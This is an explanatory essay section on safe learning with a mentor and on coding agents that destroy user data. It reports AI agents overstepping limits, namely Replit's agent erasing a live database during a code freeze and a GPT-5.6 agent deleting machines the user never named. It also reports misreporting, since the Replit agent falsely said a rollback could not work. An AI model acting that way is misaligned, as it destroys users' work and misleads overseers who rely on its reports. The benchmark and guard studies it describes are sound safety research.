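To learn from a limited number of demonstrations, the agent must apply what it learned in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the risk by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Suppose the mentor drives down a 5-degree ramp and L is 1% per degree. On a 5.5-degree ramp, the same action adds at most 0.5% to the risk.

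This assumption alone does not protect the agent. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and we divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent identify it in the next. With L = 1, local generalisation limits the risk from a wrong choice to an average of 1 in 40,000.

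Now let the agent run for a million steps and ask the mentor 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about

e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25) ≈ 1 in 77,000

The mentor always knows the safe action, so the mentor faces no risk. More generally, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

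### When asking for help is enough

The mentor's policy in this example is impossible to learn from a few demonstrations, because it contains 10,000 unrelated choices. Many policies are simpler. If a mentor uses every ramp below a certain slope, and the agent has seen the mentor use an 8-degree ramp and refuse a 9-degree ramp, only slopes between 8 and 9 degrees remain uncertain.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can learn the mentor's policy safely if that policy belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if there were no danger. Both the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero as the number of steps grows. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, gives less weight to those that disagree with the demonstrations, and chooses one according to these weights. The agent takes the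 action that this policy recommends only if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help.

The learning part limits the number of mistakes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Suppose the agent makes at most 50 mistakes, L is 0.1, and the agent asks whenever the nearest example is more than 0.001 away. The total added risk is then at most

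50 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.5%

A smaller distance would make the agent safer but require it to ask the mentor more often. To have an example within 0.001 of every situation, the agent needs on the order of 1,000 examples if one number describes a situation, and a billion if three numbers do.

### Mistakes that change what happens next

The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. But an agent's mistakes affect which situations it faces later, so in their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues let the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows with every further step.

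Plaut and colleagues found that almost the same algorithm works in this harder setting. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, the algorithm's guarantee holds for every possible payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. For any set of states, one of these functions can describe the chance of moving into that set. An agent that does nearly as well as its mentor under all these functions must therefore end up in states much like those its mentor would reach. They prove that the reward the agent loses is at most T + 1 times the bound on its total regret from catastrophes. If that bound is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 of a possible million points.

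An agent like this could avoid the stairs and use the harmless ramp without ever having fallen, because its mentor does the same. It would pass the test of selective avoidance that the lava-avoiding robot failed. But it would know only that the mentor avoids falling, not how bad a fall would be.

The number of questions the agent may need to ask is a serious limitation. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on the share of steps at which it asks is proportional to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the total number of steps. If we ignore the other factors, the bound for a million steps is 3% when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10. With ten numbers, it falls to 1% only after 10^44 steps, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers. A real agent might ask less often, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

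### Whether the mentor is safe enough

A guarantee that an agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent with no regret still has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

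Safety also depends on whether the mentor demonstrates actions or judges the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if they would never carry it out themselves because it is too complicated to stumble upon. In that case, it is safer for the agent to ask "What would you do here?" than "May I do this?" But when the mentor can reliably recognise danger, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer having a human block dangerous actions to using their own method, because blocking interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

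The mentor in these models also answers before anything else happens. This is realistic for a robot that can wait at the top of the stairs for help, but not for a car that is about to hit somebody.

### Whether the agent knows when to ask

The agents in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues must measure perfectly how far each new situation is from those the mentor has already handled. In practice, no one yet knows how to detect unfamiliar situations reliably. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations and its detector misses one in a thousand. The agent will act without help in ten of them. If each of those ten carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 65%.

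Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent use probabilities instead of distances, so they do not need such a detector. Their guarantees hold only if their initial hypotheses include the true environment and the true mentor policy. A finite list of hypotheses makes the calculation possible but is likely to leave out the true environment. An unlimited list is more likely to include it, but no computer can do the calculation.

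### Whether similar situations are equally dangerous

Local generalisation fails where a small difference separates safety from disaster. Suppose the robot describes its situation only by its position on a floor plan, and driving forward is safe 10 centimetres before the stairs but certain to cause a fall at the edge. The risk rises from 0 to 1 over 10 centimetres, so L must be at least 10 per metre. To limit the added risk of a single mistake to 0.1%, the robot would have to ask the mentor whenever the nearest example was more than a tenth of a millimetre away.

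A better description would include the distance to the nearest drop, so the agent would treat the edge as very different from the level floor behind it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would not count as similar under a suitable description. The agent does not need to know this description itself, but it must be able to measure distances that reflect it. Somebody therefore still has to specify which differences matter, or the agent has to learn this from data that may not include the harm.

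Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple and the situations that arise are partly random.

They would also like to find methods that work without a mentor, for example by learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, and so avoid a fatal case. The present model does not include this kind of learning.

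## Coding agents that delete data

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, write programs and run commands on a computer. Unlike the delivery robot, which began with no information about stairs, a language model was trained on many accounts of lost data and can explain why people make backups. Coding agents are therefore a good test of whether a written description of harm can replace the experience of it.

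To avoid a harmful deletion, an agent has to recognise that a command destroys data and give the loss enough weight when deciding what to do. A backup can prevent the loss even if the agent does neither.

### Why a deletion can cost the agent nothing

Programmers usually keep their work in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. Saving a version is called a *commit*. Edits made since the last commit exist only in the working files, and a single command can overwrite those files with the committed version.

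Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that the training program deletes after each task. The agent earns 1 point if its code passes a set of tests. It finds an uncommitted edit that conflicts with its own work. It has a 90% chance of passing if it discards the edit and a 70% chance if it works around it, so discarding the edit earns 0.2 points more on average.

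With a real user, the edit might be a morning's work, worth 5 points in the same units. Discarding it would then have a value of 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. The sandbox has no user, so the reward never includes this loss. An agent could have this reward gap and still describe the user's loss accurately. For commercial agents, this is a hypothesis rather than a documented account of how developers train them.

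OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new coding model, states that the company's Codex agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. This fits the hypothesis, because agents that had seldom trained alongside a user would have had little reason to preserve such edits. But they may also have mistaken the edits for their own errors.

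OpenAI adds that ordinary requests can lead agents to run dangerous commands. An agent told to "clean the folder" might run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. An agent told to "reset the branch" might run `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits.

### A deleted database and three wrong machines

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

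Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce that explanation whatever led it to run the command.

The second case involves GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal case from OpenAI's system card. A user approved removing three named virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find them, so it chose three different machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted coding workspaces, which may have destroyed uncommitted work. OpenAI warned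 that the model could be too persistent and could assume that an action was allowed unless explicitly prohibited. It recommended supervising the agent during longer jobs.

Customers complained of similar behaviour. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, had given the agent full access to his computer and published a screenshot of it running `rm -rf` there. eWeek reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later contacted him and offered help.

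None of these accounts establishes that training was at fault. The agents may have lost track of an instruction, misunderstood what the user had approved, or had more access than the task required. The OECD incident database entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the deletions to "malfunction and misalignment" in how the model interpreted instructions and permissions. However, an AI system wrote that explanation from press coverage, so it is not the finding of an investigation.

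The virtual machine case also shows that knowing deletion is permanent is not enough. The user had approved a permanent deletion, and the agent's mistake was to choose other machines when it could not find the right ones. Suppose such an agent is 95% sure that it has found the right machine. Deleting the machine saves 1 unit of time, but if the agent is wrong, the user loses 200 units of work. The expected result is 1 − 0.05 × 200 = −9, so the agent should ask first, even though it is probably right. If it had learned in training to count the loss as zero, it would delete the machine at any level of confidence.

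### Rewarding an agent for keeping a user's edits

OpenAI had already covered data-destructive actions in its card for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. A second program played this user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line tool so that the agent would discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

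In the sandbox example, any reward above 0.2 for keeping the edit changes the agent's decision. But a reward of 0.3 would be too small on a task where discarding the edit raised the chance of passing by 0.4, even if the edit had taken just as long to write. The agent learns to leave edits alone without learning what they are worth to the user.

OpenAI developed a new test to measure the effect. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the scores for three models and results from a harder set of long tasks, in which the agent had to undo its own changes and leave the user's work intact. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

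| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user work in long tasks | Undoes its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

If the scores are shares of tests passed, the failure rate on the first test fell from 24% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 12% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The simulated user may have caused the drop, but the models also differed in other ways, and OpenAI ran its earlier tests with extra instructions to be cautious.

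GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the previous model on the long tasks. What it had learned about conflicting edits did not help it separate its own changes from the user's after hours of mixed work. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained agents on that specific problem, again with simulated user work. The score for preserving the user's work rose from 0.08 to 0.53, but the agent still failed this part of the test almost half the time.

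OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the test as completing a task without overwriting user changes and data that the testers deliberately put in the way. It also gives a combined score for both preserving the data and completing the task correctly.

| Model | Preserves the data | Preserves the data and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
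| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score is needed because an agent that did nothing would preserve all the data, just as an agent with a very high penalty for impact causes no side effects. The columns differ by 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that in more than a third of the tests it left the data alone but did not complete the task correctly.

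When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data, it left out the extra cautious instructions it had used with earlier models. Sol's slightly lower score may therefore reflect the missing instructions as well as a change in the model. OpenAI also found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low.

A score of 0.83 means that the agent destroyed data in 17% of tests, and the testers created a conflict in every test. The rate in ordinary tasks depends on how often such conflicts arise. If one real task in 500 involved a conflict and the agent handled it as badly as in the test, it would overwrite data about once in 2,900 tasks. If customers ran 100,000 tasks a day, that would happen about 34 times a day.

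The scores also record only what the agents did. An agent that overwrote a file may not have recognised that the file mattered, or may have recognised this but given it too little weight. OpenAI has since released newer models, and its *Deployment safety* page lists cards for several members of the GPT-6 family.

### Teaching a small model what its tools do

An experiment with smaller models comes closer to separating what a model knows about harm from how much weight it gives that harm. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office where a language model manages a calendar, contacts, email and a task list through 18 tools. Each tool has one of four declared effects. It only computes something, reads data, changes data in a way the user can correct later, or does something nobody can undo. Sending an email is in the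 last group, called destructive, because the recipients will have read it.

The instructions explicitly require the model to get confirmation before any irreversible action. A checking program then replays the model's actions and uses the declared effects to find violations, so no person or second model has to judge whether an action was safe.

The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Before any extra training, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, even though it had been given the rule to confirm first. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending email.

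Kovalenko and Redchych trained the model on about 6,000 examples of correct behaviour in the office, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning. On new tasks of the same kinds, success rose from 53% to 99%, and the first version of the trained model committed no violations. The model learned this caution without losing any data or receiving a penalty for a deletion.

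### A habit tied to the names of tools

Kovalenko and Redchych tested what had transferred by putting the models in an online shop with 17 tools that were absent from training. The rules in the instructions were the same, and the irreversible actions were paying, cancelling an order and requesting a refund.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed in the shop | Destructive calls without confirmation, in 547 tasks |
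|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 |
| Main trained version | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effects written in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained to decline when no offered tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |

The main trained version completed more tasks than the original but asked for confirmation less reliably. The trained versions in the first comparison each bought an item without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. If the user then objected to the wording of the model's answer, the model sometimes paid again. Two other families of small models also asked less reliably in the shop after the office training than before it.

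The version in the third row tests whether the model lacked information. Its tool descriptions marked which tools were destructive, and a third of the office training examples used different names for the office tools so that the model could not rely on names alone. The number of unconfirmed destructive calls fell only from 24 to 19, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share of purchase tasks in which the model paid only after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Telling the model which tools were destructive therefore helped only a little.

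The researchers also trained the model on examples of what not to do, which made it more careful in the shop mainly by making it less useful there. They collected 7,580 pairs of a good and a bad next step, including pairs in which the bad step was to delete something and the good step was to ask. Training the model to prefer the good step in each pair reduced unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop to 5, but the share of completed tasks fell by 16.6 percentage points compared with a version trained for equally long on good examples alone. Two other methods, which made the bad step less likely, left 16 such calls and also lowered the share of completed tasks.

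### The question that no version learned to ask

Some of the office tests covered situations that were missing from training. In two kinds of task, the user gave a first name shared by two contacts. The model had instructions to ask when it lacked necessary information, and even a lucky guess counted as a failure. The original Qwen3-4B and every trained version scored 0% on both kinds. When scheduling a meeting, the first trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks.

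It also deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks. When a request concerned a sender who had never written, the model replied to that sender anyway in 29 of 47 cases. As with the three virtual machines, the agent acted when it should have told the user that something was missing. The original model handled missing senders correctly in 75% of tasks, compared with 19% for the main trained version. Training it to decline when a necessary tool was missing raised the 19% to 58%, so that training carried over to missing senders.

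Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model needs positive examples of each decision it has to make, including the decision to ask. The theory of asking for help assumes that an agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar, but in this case two contacts with the same name looked familiar enough for the model to proceed without asking.

The simulated user confirmed every proposal it recognised, even a proposal to act on the wrong item. These models are also far smaller than those in commercial coding agents, and larger models may generalise better. Still, Kovalenko and Redchych cite *ClawsBench*, a test in which agents handling mail, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs even when they had full supporting software.

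### Scoring whether a call can be undone

If an agent does not reliably give irreversible actions enough weight, a separate program can assess them instead. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. For every tool that changes something, a person records whether another call could restore the earlier state, and how. POLAR searches these records for a way to restore that state and gives it a score between 0 and 1.

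| What the entry states | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool restores the earlier state exactly | w |
| The tool can undo its own effect while a certain condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another tool undoes the effect at some cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number between 0 and 1 for costs such as a cancellation fee. If w is 1 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.9. A series of calls gets the lowest score of any call in it, so if two calls score 0.9 and an email scores 0, the series scores 0. The main version of POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80. POLAR checks conditions against the current database, not against the agent's description of it.

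Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service agents, not coding agents, for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared it with an unguarded agent and with a setup where a second language model judged each tool call before it ran. The table gives the average task reward for a smaller and a larger Qwen model.

| Agent and setting | No guard | Second model judges | POLAR |
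|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, shop | 0.383 | 0.349 | 0.173 |

Six agents in three settings gave 18 comparisons. POLAR earned a higher reward than the model acting as judge in all six airline comparisons but in only two of the other twelve. It also beat the unguarded agent in eight of the 18. The judge was only an adaptation of an earlier method, so these results do not show whether written rules are generally better or worse than a model's judgement.

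The reward also does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, which the airline's tools did not have. POLAR then blocked nearly every call that would have changed anything, yet Qwen3-8B's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full version. Much of the benefit in the airline tasks may therefore have come from stopping a weak agent from making any changes.

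In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system, though customers may well have asked for them. Whether an action is reversible does not show whether the user wants it. In the virtual machine case, if the machines the user had named had no backups but the three others did, a reversibility check alone could have blocked the approved deletion and allowed the wrong one. The guard would also have needed to compare the targets with the names the user had given.

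Another version of POLAR asks the user for confirmation instead of refusing. It seems better suited to such cases, but Kang and colleagues had no reliable records to compare its results against. Every version depends on the person who writes the entries. If that person lists a way to undo a call but forgets its effect on the outside world, POLAR may approve the call.

### What a backup changes

Replit's rollback recovered Lemkin's data, although the agent had said this was impossible. Whether a deletion is permanent depends on how the particular machine is set up, and an agent cannot learn this from general reading about data loss. It has to check whether there is a recent copy that it can restore.

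A backup reduces the loss from a mistake without changing the agent. Suppose an agent destroys $1,000 worth of work once in 2,000 tasks, an average loss of 50 cents per task. If a backup recovers all but $20 of that work, the average loss falls to 1 cent, even though the agent makes the mistake just as often. An hourly backup can still miss up to an hour of work, and a backup of committed versions misses every uncommitted edit. Backups also can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email that somebody has already read.

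Limiting an agent's access also protects some data. By default, OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox with no network connection, where the agent can edit only files inside the current project. This protects the rest of the computer, but not the user's uncommitted edits in the project. Users can also approve commands outside the sandbox, and an agent with full access to a computer can delete any backups stored there along with the original files. Backups therefore have to be stored where the agent has no permission to change them.
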